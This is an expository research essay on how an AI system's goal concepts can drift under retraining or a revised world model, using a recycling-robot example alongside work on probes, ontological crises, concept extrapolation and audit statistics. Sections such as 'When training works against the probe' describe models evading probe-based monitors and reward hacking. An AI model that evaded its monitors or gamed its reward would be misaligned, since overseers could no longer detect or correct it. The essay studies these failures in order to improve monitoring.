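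The fourth step tests which information the robot acts on. After the lids have moved, an engineer can take the activations of a can, (3, 1), and lower the first number to 1. The robot's score then falls below the cut-off, so the robot leaves the can on the belt. Raising the second number to 3 has no effect. The goal therefore depends only on the first number, which no longer separates cans from lids.

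Du and colleagues ran such a test on a real model by adding the directions that reinforcement learning had strengthened to the original model's activations. The share of answers that were both correct and in the required format rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, close to the trained model's 17.5%. The share in the required format rose from 9.2% to 60.0%, while the share that were correct regardless of format rose much less. The strengthened features mainly affected how the model presented its answers, but without the intervention, researchers might have mistaken them for better mathematical reasoning.

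Dingeto reports the opposite result in a small language model. Extra training made chosen words easy to read from the model's activations, but altering the activations at that point barely changed its behaviour. A probe can therefore read information almost perfectly even when the model hardly uses it.

### How a new probe can hide the change

When a probe fails, the natural repair is to refit it, and many monitoring systems need this regularly. But a probe learns whatever distinction its labels make. After the lids have moved, cans give activations of (3, 1), the affected lids (3, 3) and everything else (1, 3). If one engineer fits a probe with labels that count only cans as aluminium, it learns to accept items whose second activation is below 2. If another engineer takes her labels from the robot's own output, which also counts the affected lids as aluminium, her probe learns to accept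 items whose first activation is above 2. Each probe matches its own labels without error.

Both engineers can report a perfect aluminium probe for the same network. The first has found information that the robot doesn't use, while the second has found the robot's goal but mistakenly called it aluminium. If the plant refits its probe every month with the robot's latest labels, the probe will track the concept as it changes, and its accuracy will never fall. Labels from a source independent of the robot would prevent this, but they cost more.

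This problem affects any repair that adapts the instrument to the network. In *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026) studied a process much like the plant's monthly retraining. They trained two language models, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, for five generations on text that the previous generation had written, and trained matching models for just as long on fresh text from a standard collection. By the fifth generation, the self-trained Pythia's perplexity on ordinary text, a measure of how badly a model predicts it, was 2.13 times that of its match. For Gemma the ratio was 1.46.

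Dictionaries fitted to the original models described each new generation less well, at least in Pythia and in the later layers of Gemma. Adapting the dictionary to each generation largely restored its ability to reproduce the activations, but in Pythia the individual features remained less useful. Probes recovered when they could use the whole dictionary but not when they were restricted to one, two or five features, so the information was still there but spread over more features. Gemma's results varied from layer to layer.

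A two-dimensional example shows why both can happen at once. Suppose a concept contributes 2 units along a feature that points in the direction (1, 0), and a second feature points along (0, 1). If both features are turned by 45°, the dictionary can still reproduce every vector exactly, but the concept now appears as about 1.41 units on each feature. Someone inspecting the features one at a time would no longer find the concept on the first feature alone. An engineer who judged the repair only by how well the dictionary reproduced the activations would think it had succeeded, and might keep using the old names for features they no longer fit.

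### When training works against the probe

Ordinary training moves a concept away from its probe by accident, but training can also reward a model for getting a low score from the probe. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) used probes during training to discourage behaviour such as cheating on tests, then asked whether monitors could still detect the relevant concepts. They distinguish five levels of monitoring to separate a concept that one fixed detector misses from one that is no longer represented in a layer.

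In their account, a monitor can lose track of a concept because the concept drifts to another direction, disappears from the layer, or survives in a form that no linear probe can read. As an example of the third case, suppose that items with the concept give (1, 1) or (−1, −1), while items without it give (1, −1) or (−1, 1). Both groups have the same average, and no straight line separates them. But multiplying the two numbers gives 1 for every item with the concept and −1 for every item without it. Someone using only linear probes would wrongly conclude that the concept had gone.

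In most settings that Fel and colleagues tested, a refitted linear probe was enough to recover the concept. This is encouraging for monitoring, but a refitted probe shows only that the network still contains a distinction matching the labels. The network may use a different distinction to pursue its goal.

### Goals that depend on a changing encoder

The same experiments come close to the case that matters most for goal concepts, in which the reward itself depends on an encoder that keeps changing. Fel and colleagues penalise a model when a probe detects an unwanted concept in the activations for its output. Those activations can come from the current model, which changes with every update, or from a frozen copy of the original. Let τ be the text the model produces, π(τ) its probability, z the probe's score and ρ(z) the resulting penalty. If the scores come from the current model, the gradient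 of the expected penalty has two parts:

E[ρ(z) ∇log π(τ)] + E[ρ′(z) ∇z].

The first part makes the model less likely to produce text that the probe scores highly. The second changes the activations so that the same text gets a lower score. If a robot's goal were to avoid steel, the first would correspond to picking up less steel and the second to altering its steel detector. Engineers can block the second part, but the probe's scores for the same text still change because the model that supplies the activations keeps learning.

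Fel and colleagues ran a test with reward hacking, where a model earns its reward without doing the task properly. When they left the second part in place, training suppressed the hacking but badly damaged the original probe, although refitting repaired it. In a separate test on harmful answers, they compared a reward based on a frozen copy with continuously updated probes. The reward based on the frozen copy produced less harmful models at the same level of usefulness and left the concept easier to monitor.

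This is indirect evidence that a goal is safer when it depends on a frozen encoder. However, the comparison changed more than the encoder, since one reward used a fixed direction and the others used probes that were repeatedly refitted. The test also did not measure what the probes had come to refer to. A model can get a low score by learning to evade a detector, without any change in what the detector refers to.

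Freezing only part of the system can be worse than freezing nothing. Zholus and colleagues froze the encoder that turns their robot's goal picture into numbers. Suppose an engineer instead froze only the goal's numbers, storing the goal of having a can in the gripper as (3, 1), and retraining then rotated the encoder's outputs by a quarter turn. A can would now be encoded as (1, −3), at a summed absolute distance of 2 + 4 = 6 from the stored goal, and a steel lid as (3, −1), at a distance of 0 + 2 = 2. The robot would pursue steel, although the encoder still represents both materials as clearly as before and the stored numbers have not changed. Re-encoding the goal picture after each update would fix this case, but it would not stop the encodings of lids from moving closer to those of cans, as they do in the second kind of retraining.

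### A frozen network whose readings invert

A frozen network can still represent the same statement differently in different contexts. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, looked for a "factuality" direction in Gemma 3 27B, a language model whose weights stayed fixed throughout. They asked it general yes-or-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, supplied both answers in turn, and fitted a probe to separate the true answers from the false ones. Their summary measure, the margin, is

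Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)],

where φ is the probe's score, q a question, a⁺ its true answer and a⁻ its false one. A positive margin means that the probe ranks true answers above false ones overall. A negative margin means that it has them the wrong way round.

Lampinen and colleagues' first probe inverted after the user announced that it was "opposite day" and a few reversed answers followed. It may have been tracking the answer the model was expected to give, which is normally the true one. They therefore fitted a second probe to identify the true answers both in ordinary conversations and in opposite-day ones.

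They then ran the model through two prewritten conversations, one about whether it was conscious and one in which it praised the spiritual power of chakras and ended up describing itself as a god. The margin stayed positive for general questions but became negative for questions about each conversation's topic, meaning that the probe scored false answers as more factual than true ones. The accuracy of the model's own answers also fell, from 77.8% to 0% on questions about chakras and from 86.4% to 36.4% on questions about consciousness, but only from 99% to 95% on general questions.

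The direction's referent may have changed, the model may have taken on a role, or the probe may have been faulty from the start. A general failure of the probe seems unlikely, because it still worked on general questions in the same conversations. But it may always have tracked something other than truth, such as what the speaker in the current conversation would consider true. The two would nearly always coincide in the examples used to fit the probe, much as "aluminium" and "aluminium or the alloy" coincided before the first delivery. If so, the referent did not change, and the researchers' name for the direction was wrong.

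Lampinen and colleagues favour an explanation in terms of roles, and several of their results support it. When the model read an argument between two copies of itself about whether they were conscious, the margin swung back and forth as the speaker changed. Science fiction stories clearly presented as stories had much less effect. After the chakra conversation, a single exchange in which the model criticised its earlier answers partly reversed the shift in the readings. In the slow-switching case, reference changes only after long exposure, so a reversal within one exchange looks more like a new role than a new referent. However, a quick change of referent remains possible on theories that let a concept's present use fix what it refers to.

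Lampinen and colleagues tested only a few conversations, and the effect was weaker in a 12-billion-parameter version of the model and almost absent in a 4-billion-parameter one. They measured the activations after supplying each answer, so we can't conclude from the readings that the factuality direction caused the model's own answers to change.

In a separate test, they pushed the activations before an answer along a direction that normally made the model more likely to say yes. After the consciousness conversation, the push still had much the same effect, but after the chakra conversation, it made the model more likely to say no. An intervention that confirms a concept's role in one context may give the opposite result in another, so the fourth step of the comparison needs repeating in the contexts where the system will operate.

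The practical risk for a goal concept is the same under all three explanations. Suppose an agent were rewarded whenever its answer scored high on the factuality probe. In the middle of the chakra conversation, it would tend to get more reward by giving false answers, even though neither its weights nor the probe had changed. A designer could score each answer without the preceding conversation, where the probe works better, but an answer such as "yes, the second one" can't be judged true or false without that conversation.

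## When a revised world model gives the goal a new target

Retraining and long conversations can change how a network encodes the things it already recognises. A system can also revise its world model so that it recognises different things. Suppose the plant's engineers install the density sensor and fit a new model to its readings, and this model has no "aluminium" category for the goal to refer to.

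Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, called this kind of difficulty an ontological crisis. A utility function U gives each state of a model a number, with higher numbers for states that better serve the goal. If U covers only the old model's states, it has no value for a state that exists only in the new one. In de Blanc's example, an agent that knows classical physics aims to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it calculates from the movement of atoms. A quantum model may not contain atoms as separate objects, so the agent has nothing to calculate the temperature from.

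People will notice the crisis if the robot's program finds no entry for "aluminium" and stops, because someone then has to decide what the robot should collect. They may not notice it if a translation procedure fills the gap automatically.

### Four squares become five

De Blanc proposed such a procedure for small models with a finite number of hidden states. Its main component is a map φ from the new states to the old ones. For each new state t, φ gives a probability φ(s | t) to every old state s, and the new state's utility is the average

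U_new(t) = Σₛ φ(s | t) U(s).

To choose φ, the procedure also fits a map φ⁻¹ in the opposite direction, which need not be an exact inverse. Let Tˣ be a model's table of transition probabilities for action x, and A its table of what the agent sees in each state, with subscript 0 for the old model and 1 for the new. The procedure chooses the two maps that minimise

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹).

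D adds up the Kullback–Leibler divergences between matching columns of two tables. It is zero if the second table reproduces the first exactly, and it grows as the match gets worse. (De Blanc's printed formula has an extra map in each of the two A terms, which conflicts with his explanation. The version above follows the explanation.)

The first term compares two predictions of what an action will do in a given state of the new model. One is the new model's own prediction. The other comes from translating the state into the old model, predicting the action's result there, and translating that result back. The closer the two predictions are, the smaller the term. The comparison doesn't use the states' labels, because de Blanc wanted the translation to depend only on the structure of the two models.

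De Blanc tried the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right end. It can move left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. A search from random starting points found several solutions, and the best of ten runs gave the translation below. The last row adds a goal that de Blanc did not consider.

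| New square | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old square | 1 | 2 | 2 or 3, about half each | 3 | 4 |
| Utility if the goal is the right end | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Utility if the goal is the old second square | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The result for the right end agrees with common sense, but this goal is easy to translate because the right end looks different from every other square in both models. If the goal had been to stand on the second square, the agent would now get half credit for standing on the middle one, even though no programmer had decided that the middle square was half as good.

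De Blanc observes that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers it. That holds for the two ends, but a round trip from the new middle square returns to it only 28% of the time. A cautious designer could use such figures to detect that the translation is uncertain. The utilities alone don't reveal this, because each new state is assigned an average of old utilities, which always exists and lies between the lowest and highest old values, however badly the two models match.

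### Two alloys in place of one metal

The plant's case is worse than the middle square because the translation can score perfectly and still change what the robot collects. Suppose the old model had two states for an item, "aluminium" and "other". The new model uses the density readings to split "aluminium" into alloy A, the mostly aluminium metal normally used in drinks cans, and alloy B, the supplier's look-alike. Both alloys give the same scan. Leaving out the occasional steel lid, 392 of every 1,000 items give an aluminium-type scan, 360 of them alloy A and 32 alloy B.

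| What "aluminium" becomes | Aluminium-type scans predicted | Items that count towards the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Alloy A | 392 | 360 |
| Alloy B | 392 | 32 |
| Either alloy | 392 | 392 |

The new model's predicted share of aluminium-type scans is 0.360 × 1 + 0.032 × 1 + 0.608 × 0 = 0.392. The goal does not appear in this calculation, so changing the goal can't change the prediction. The old model predicted that a piece of aluminium would give a certain scan, feel light in the gripper and not stick to a magnet. These predictions are true under all three translations, whether "aluminium" means alloy A, alloy B or both. Prediction error therefore can't show which translation kept the referent. Better data wouldn't help either, because it would improve the model equally under all three goals.

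One old belief, that everything with this scan is aluminium, does favour "either alloy". But an Englishman of 1750 could have held a similar belief about water, and on Putnam's view that would not have made XYZ water.

De Blanc's procedure chooses "either alloy". Only the old "aluminium" state produces an aluminium-type scan, so φ has to map both alloys to it, and both get the full utility. In the other direction, φ⁻¹ could divide the old "aluminium" between the alloys in any proportion and still reproduce the scans. If items arrive in random order, the transition terms are smallest when alloy A gets 360/392 of it, or about 92%. All four parts of the formula are then exactly zero. By the procedure's own standard this is a flawless translation, and there is no half-and-half column to serve as a warning. Yet it treats the old "aluminium" as 8% look-alike metal, although no such metal had reached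 the plant when the engineers labelled their examples. (De Blanc assumed that both models use the same sensors and left new sensors to later work, so this example applies his formula only to the scans.)

The concept's history distinguishes the three translations, but the formula has no term for history. Even with a complete history, we would need a theory of reference to choose among the translations, as the disagreement between anchoring and deference showed.

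The robot could also discover the two alloys by handling them. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent that starts on the left with probability 0.7 and sees its true side through a camera. Later, its probability of starting on the right becomes 0.7, and at the same time the camera begins to show a mirror image. The agent still sees "left" 70% of the time, and may not notice the change until it moves and the picture shifts the wrong way. Similarly, a robot that squeezed every container might find that some dent more easily than others. It would then know that there were two alloys, but not which one its goal referred to.

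An equal fit doesn't make the translations equally likely in practice. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) criticises the assumption that training is equally likely to produce any reward function consistent with the training data. On that assumption, an agent that had never met a snake in training would be as likely to learn to steal one as to walk away from it. The paper argues that trained systems learn to respond to relevant features of situations, which makes some extensions much more likely than others. This is a good reason to ignore bizarre translations, but "alloy A" and "either alloy" are both natural categories, so a preference for natural categories gives no reason to expect one over the other.

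### What a diamond maximiser would need

Ontology identification is the general problem of finding a goal's intended target inside an unfamiliar model. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* introduces it with an imaginary machine that turns as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Diamond seems easy to define, since the machine can count the carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms. If designers can't specify even this goal, they have little hope of specifying a vaguer one such as human welfare.

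Engineers who give a machine a goal about diamonds may not know what diamond ultimately consists of, because physicists may yet find something beneath quarks. Even if they do know, they may not know where to find diamond in the machine's model. Arbital illustrates this second problem with AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power that considers every program that could be generating its observations. One of those programs may predict a webcam's output perfectly by simulating a world in atomic detail, but engineers have no general rule for identifying which of its stored numbers represent diamonds. Rewarding the agent for pictures of diamonds would not help, because it could put pictures in front of the webcam.

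Suppose the designers avoid the second gap by making the machine consider only worlds composed of classical atoms. Each atom is a token with a type number, and the utility function counts carbon tokens (type 6) linked to exactly four other carbon tokens. Then the machine observes the results of quantum experiments. It can't conclude that atoms have parts, because none of its hypotheses allow for that. According to Arbital, the simplest remaining hypothesis is that its observations come from an enormous computer, built of classical atoms, that is simulating quantum physics. The machine then tries to increase the amount of diamond in the world outside that computer, and its behavior would be hard to predict. This failure comes from holding the old ontology too fixed, and it produces no error message either.

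A sensible agent would instead decide that carbon atoms had always been nuclei with six protons, and go on making diamonds. Arbital calls this step utility rebinding and states that nobody has a candidate formula for it. That seems slightly too strong, since de Blanc offers a candidate for small models, though he calls his method ad hoc and says it is computationally intractable for large ontologies.

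Rebinding also raises questions that the original goal did not cover. For example, carbon-14 has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon but forms the same bonds, so the agent has to decide whether a diamond made of it counts. The old definition did not mention neutrons, and the designers' intention may not settle the matter. Alloy B raises the same question in a less exotic form. According to Arbital, the problem would probably arise long before any new physics, as soon as a system found a more efficient way to represent diamonds.

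### Goals about things nobody observes

A goal could avoid all this by referring only to sensor readings. If the robot's goal were to obtain as many aluminium-type scans as possible, any new model that predicted the scans could be used to evaluate the goal. De Blanc mentions this option, which AIXI uses, but finds it unsatisfactory. Designers care about changes in the world, and an agent can manipulate the signal that stands for them. For example, the recycling robot could scan one can 400 times. It would also collect alloy B with no change in what its goal refers to, because the goal would never have been about aluminium.

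In *The Pointers Problem*, John Wentworth explains why the goals people care about are rarely of this safe kind. He models a person as an agent that maximises expected utility. Most variables in the person's world model, including trees, cars and other people's happiness, are latent, which means the person infers them and never observes them directly. People want others to be happy, not just to look happy, and they care about some people they will never meet. The inputs to their utility function are therefore variables in their own world model, which may correspond to nothing in anyone else's model. Wentworth gives the example of a person who values the happiness of ghosts.

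He concludes that an AI system acting for such a person has two bad options. If it uses the person's world model, its predictions may be wrong. If it uses a better model, the variables that the person's values depend on may not exist in that model. The recycling robot faces the same choice between its own earlier world model and its revised one.

Notation from *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) shows how such a goal can change without any edit to the values in it. The paper writes a person's evaluation of a course of events ξ as

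G(ξ) = Σ_ω λ(ξ, ω) R(ω),

where ω ranges over the features the person recognises, R(ω) is the value of each feature, and λ(ξ, ω) is the extent to which it is present. The function λ is the person's ontology. For the robot, let R be 1 for aluminium and 0 for everything else, and let ξ be a day at the plant. If λ counts only alloy A, the day is worth 360. If a revised λ counts both alloys, the same day is worth 392. An auditor who compared only the old and new values of R would find them identical.

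A robot with a goal about the metal itself would also have to treat its scans as fallible evidence. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes an agent trained to answer questions about the weather from written reports. When the wind measurement changes so that the report reads "no wind" whatever the weather, a "robustly capable" agent stops relying on the report and answers from its prior expectation or from the other measurements. But the paper defines an agent as a map from each possible change in the environment to a policy, so the agent is given the change by definition. A robot that receives the same scans before and after the first delivery does not have that information.

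### What a safe extension would imply

Perhaps a better procedure could extend a concept to new cases with a guarantee that it never went wrong. *Implications of automated ontology identification* argues that this would have consequences too strong to believe. In its set-up, a predictor forecasts sensor data, and a reporter uses the predictor's internal computations to answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a diamond is still in a vault. People can supply correct answers only for a limited "easy set" of cases. The procedure has to find a reporter that meets two requirements:

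- It never answers yes when the true answer is no, although it may answer no when the true answer is yes.
- It answers yes to at least one case outside the easy set.

Either requirement is trivial without the other, since a reporter that always says no can't wrongly say yes, and a random one will sometimes say yes to new cases. Together, they allow the following process:

1. Label the easy set by hand and run the procedure on it.
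2. Take a new case to which the reporter answers yes. The guarantee means that the answer is correct.
3. Add that case to the labelled set.
4. Train a new predictor, and repeat from the first step with the larger set.

As long as a suitable predictor always exists, the process can't settle on a final set that leaves out any case. A finite number of labels on easy cases would then determine the answer to every case, including cases so strange that people would have to rethink what they meant by "diamond". According to the post, people rethink concepts partly in light of what they value. For example, the organisers of a paragliding event distinguished licensed from unlicensed pilots. Then a very experienced pilot arrived from abroad without a local licence. The organisers could have extended the distinction in several reasonable ways, and they chose one that served their purposes. Labels on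 easy factual questions contain no information about such purposes, so it is hard to see how a procedure could learn which extension to choose from those labels.

The post does not claim to prove that such procedures are impossible, and its comments contain several good objections. One is that a procedure could keep solving new cases forever and still never solve some others. Suppose the task is to decide whether a Hungarian essay is about astrology, and the easy set contains only short essays. At each step, the procedure could handle slightly longer texts by deleting a space from the end and classifying what remains. It could do this forever without learning to classify a long essay that ends in a full stop.

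Other commenters object to treating the reporter's answers as no less certain than human labels. If each of 100 added labels had an independent 99% chance of being correct, the chance that all were correct would be about 37%. The post acknowledges that the absolute guarantee is unrealistic and suggests that weaker guarantees might allow a similar process. But the process can't create information missing from the original labels and assumptions.

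The objection most relevant to the alloys starts from two possible worlds that have identical easy cases but different correct answers in some hard case. A safe reporter must then answer no in that hard case. Before the first delivery, every labelled example at the plant fits both "alloy A" and "either alloy", so a reporter with a real guarantee could never say yes to alloy B, whatever the engineers had meant. The post replies that this argument would seem to rule out ordinary learning too, although classifiers do learn to tell cats from dogs. But ordinary learning has no guarantee. It works when the learner's assumptions happen to suit the problem, and in the case of the alloys those assumptions are in doubt.

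### Staying away from unclear cases

One commenter argues that a system only needs to recognise easy cases, solve some difficult but clear ones, and label the rest "ambiguous". For example, a planner asked to keep a diamond safe can reject any plan that takes it apart and rebuilds it molecule by molecule, without deciding whether the result would be the same diamond. It can choose a plan that leaves the diamond in the vault.

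This reply greatly weakens the argument, because the process can now stop before it reaches the cases that call for a new decision. The post already answers it by pointing out that knowing where to stop also requires knowledge of people's values. A comment thread gives the example of an operation that turns a dog into its exact mirror image, molecule by molecule. Every organ would look healthy, but the dog would starve because its body could not use any food on Earth. A mirror-image diamond would be as good as the original. So a system that had learned from ordinary dogs and diamonds would have to stop at the mirror-image dog but could safely continue past the mirror-image diamond.

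Still, a system can be more cautious than it needs to be. If it refuses to reverse diamonds as well as dogs, it loses very little. The recycling robot could leave every piece of alloy B on the belt and lose at most 32 of 392 items. The losses grow if a system treats every unfamiliar can as ambiguous, and competitors may then prefer a less careful one. More fundamentally, the robot can't avoid an unclear case unless it recognises that the case is unclear. When it had only the scans, each piece of alloy B looked like a clear case of aluminium.

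### Armstrong's candidates

Stuart Armstrong's concept extrapolation offers a way to find the unclear cases. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a podcast interview, he uses "model splintering" for what happens when the features used to define a goal stop occurring together. His example is a set of photographs in which smiling people have the word "happy" written across them and unsmiling people have the word "sad". The photographs don't determine whether the goal of a system trained on them concerns the faces or the words. If the system is later given an unsmiling face labelled "happy", it should produce both interpretations as candidates rather than silently continue with one. It could then ask a person, or choose actions that are good under both interpretations.

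Unlike monitoring the world model's accuracy, this method compares goals with each other, so it can show that they differ even when every prediction is correct. It also needs no new labels. Armstrong describes a set of training images in which one handwritten digit stands above another, and the two are always both zeros or both ones. The label could depend on the upper digit, the lower digit or any small curve within either. Unlabelled images of a zero above a one then show that the upper and lower digits can differ, which makes those two candidates worth considering. At the plant, unlabelled density readings would likewise show that items with the same scan can differ in density.

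What the robot does next depends on which candidates it keeps:

| Candidates on the list | Alloy A | Alloy B |
|---|---|---|
| "Alloy A" and "either alloy" | All accept it, so keep it | They disagree, so set it aside or ask |
| "Alloy A", "alloy B" and "either alloy" | They disagree | They disagree |
| "Either alloy" alone | Keep it | Keep it |

With the first list, the robot sets 32 items aside each day, and one answer about alloy B would settle all of them. With the second list, it recovers no metal until someone answers. The plant could remove "alloy B" from the list by measuring the density of items saved from before the first delivery, since the engineers labelled those items "aluminium" and none would be alloy B.

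Armstrong also suggests combining candidates mathematically, for example by adding the logarithms of their scores. Suppose the robot can collect ten items, a of alloy A and b of alloy B. If the candidates are "alloy A" and "either alloy", it maximises log a + log(a + b) by collecting ten pieces of alloy A. If they are "alloy A" and "alloy B", it maximises log a + log b by collecting five of each. This is a compromise, but five of the ten items are wrong whichever candidate is correct. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, points out that some candidates are exact opposites, so no compromise between them is possible. Armstrong agrees that such cases are difficult and describes the combination as a placeholder for a fuller method.

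Asking people has limits too. Armstrong regards it as a stopgap for present systems, and Arbital notes that an agent confused about what exists may also be confused about what counts as a programmer. A recycling robot is unlikely to be confused about who the plant manager is, but she may not know the answer if nobody has told her that there are two alloys.

### When the right candidate is missing

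All of this depends on the list of candidates including the intended interpretation. Armstrong considers that one of the bigger challenges, and thinks most of the work is done once a system has both videos of happy people and actual happy people as candidates. He believes the intended interpretation will often be easy to find, because a system with a good world model already represents people and their moods, though he says he has not proved this.

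If the intended candidate is missing, the rest may still agree. Suppose the robot's candidates are "gives an aluminium-type scan", "is light, shiny and non-magnetic" and "is metal packaging that conducts electricity well", and alloy B meets all three descriptions. The robot keeps every piece with complete confidence, and adding more candidates of the same sort would only make the agreement look stronger. The candidates would disagree, and so reveal the problem, only if one of them mentioned what the metal is made of or something closely related to it, such as density.

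Armstrong describes a similar failure in CoinRun, a video game in which an agent runs through each level to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right. When researchers moved it, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the right. A list containing only the goals "run to the right" and "reach the right-hand wall" would have shown no disagreement.

How much reassurance should an engineer take from silence? Suppose she thinks that there is a 10% chance that the goal has splintered, and an 80% chance that the right candidate is on the list. Suppose also that the detector always raises an alarm if the goal has splintered and the candidate is there, and never otherwise. If it stays silent, then

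P(splintered | silent) = (0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) ≈ 0.022.

The risk falls from 10% to about 2%, a reduction that the robot's check on itself could never provide. But this result depends on the 80% chance that the list contains the right candidate, which the detector can't be used to estimate. If that chance is only 20%, getting no alarm reduces the risk to just over 8%.

If the list of candidate goals is wrong, the robot can also raise an alarm and then make the wrong repair. Suppose the candidates are "alloy B" and "either alloy", which disagree about ordinary cans. The robot asks whether it should keep cans, the manager says yes, and the robot chooses "either alloy". Her correct answer has made the robot more confident in a goal she would have rejected.

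### Recent tests

Researchers have begun to test parts of this approach. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) measures whether AI agents recognise that a task is ambiguous and ask for help. Its score, Ask-F1, combines precision (the share of an agent's questions that were needed) with recall (the share of the task's obstacles that the questions uncovered). An agent that asked four questions, three of them needed, and uncovered three of five obstacles would have a precision of 0.75, a recall of 0.6 and a score of 2 × 0.75 × 0.6 / (0.75 + 0.6), or about 0.67. The score therefore penalises both agents that ask about everything and agents that never ask.

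Rewarding agents for good questions during training improved both precision and recall on tasks they had not practised, in both areas tested. Agents with better scores also tended to complete more tasks. These results are encouraging for the step in which a system asks questions, and they suggest that a cautious system can still be useful. But calculating recall requires a complete list of the obstacles in advance, and at the plant, nobody could have listed alloy B before learning that it existed.

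*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) calls a game level "distinguishing" if the intended goal and a substitute lead to different behavior there, so a test on that level can tell them apart. It considers a change in which such levels make up a share α of training and a larger share β of later use. In the version of CoinRun that Armstrong describes, α was 0 because the coin was always on the right. A list of candidate goals is most needed in this situation, because the training rewards alone contain no evidence about which goal the designers intended.

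*GIFT* (2026) instead tries to choose the right extension automatically. It aims to adapt a robot's learned reward to new objects and layouts, without retraining, by relying on the person's high-level intent rather than on correlations that happened to hold in training. That could rule out a goal such as "whatever gives this scan" if the person intended to recover aluminium. The robot would still have to decide whether alloy B served that intent, and a method that always produces a reward could make that decision without flagging it, as de Blanc's map does.

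Silent translation would be fairly simple to test directly. Researchers could train a robot on alloy A alone, then give it a density sensor and a belt carrying both alloys, and let it revise its model. In half of the trials, they would remove "alloy A" from the list of candidates. The main result would be how often the robot continued in those trials without asking a question. To count this, the researchers would need a record of which alloy each item was made of.

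## Checking the concept against independently labelled cases

The recycling plant can get such a record by sending some items to a laboratory for assays, which measure their composition. Each assayed item becomes a reference case, an item whose correct label someone has established independently of the system under test. Engineers can then compare the assays with the robot's decisions. No monitor that receives only the scans can detect the look-alike alloy, but an assay adds information that the scans don't contain. Assays cost money, so the plant has to decide how many it needs and which items to test.

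### An audit of sixty items

Suppose the plant picks 60 items at random from a week's kept items and investigates if four or more are not aluminium. If a share p of the kept items are not aluminium, the chance of finding exactly k of them is

P(k) = C(60, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)⁶⁰⁻ᵏ,

where C(60, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from 60. Before the alloy arrives, p is 2% because of the steel lids. Afterwards it is 10%.

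| Items that are not aluminium | Chance if p = 2% | Chance if p = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29.8% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 36.4% | 1.2% |
| 2 | 21.9% | 3.9% |
| 3 | 8.7% | 8.4% |
| 4 or more (alarm) | 3.2% | 86.3% |

The audit therefore has about a 3% chance of a false alarm and an 86% chance of detecting the change. Setting the alarm threshold at three items would raise the chance of detection to 95%, but also raise the chance of a false alarm to 12%. Setting it at five would lower the chance of a false alarm to 0.7% and the chance of detection to 73%.

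The plant can do better by recording which metal each assay finds. When alloy makes up 8% of the kept items, 60 assays have a 99% chance of including at least one piece of it. The plant has seen lids before, but even one piece of a metal that nobody there has seen is a good reason to investigate.

An audit of kept items can't reveal aluminium that the robot has stopped keeping. Suppose 1,000 items pass each day and retraining leads the robot to reject 12 aluminium foil trays that it used to keep. The kept items may still be 98% aluminium, while the trays make up 2% of the 600 or so rejected items. The chance that n random rejects include a tray is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is about 70% for 60 assays and 95% for 149. If the robot had always missed some aluminium, the plant would need more assays, because finding one piece among the rejects would not show that anything had changed.

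Engineers can concentrate the assays on rejects that scored just below the cut-off. If there are 50 of these, the plant might assay 40 of them and only 20 of the other 550. To estimate the total, it counts each piece of aluminium found in the first group as 50/40 = 1.25 items and each piece found in the second as 550/20 = 27.5. Marsigli (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, argues that such methods give unbiased estimates from fewer labels, although a badly chosen allocation can reduce the gain. The foil trays could easily make this allocation a bad one. If the retrained network confidently rejects all 12, they fall in the larger group, where 20 assays have only about a 36% chance of including one.

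### Repeating the audit

If the plant repeats the 60-item audit every month, it has about a 32% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. It also discards useful evidence from earlier audits by starting again each time. A sequential detector updates its result after every assay.

A widely used example is the Drift Detection Method (DDM), which João Gama and colleagues introduced in 2004. Let pᵢ be the error rate after i assays and sᵢ = √(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/i) its standard error. DDM stores the values p_min and s_min from the point at which pᵢ + sᵢ was lowest. With the settings that Yu, Wang and Príncipe (2018), in *Request-and-Reverify*, used in their experiments, it gives

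- a warning when pᵢ + sᵢ ≥ p_min + 2s_min
- an alarm when pᵢ + sᵢ ≥ p_min + 3s_min.

Suppose the lowest point comes after 300 assays, in which six items turned out not to be aluminium. Then p_min is 0.02 and s_min is about 0.008, so the alarm level is about 0.044. The alloy then arrives, and the first of every ten new items is not aluminium. DDM gives a warning at the 21st new assay and an alarm at the 61st. A longer record with the same error rate before the change delays the alarm. With 60 errors in 3,000 earlier assays, it would come only at the 191st new assay.

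A variant called EDDM measures the distance between errors, which in this example would fall from about 50 items to ten. According to Khan and Sadaoui, EDDM detects gradual changes better than DDM but is more sensitive to noise.

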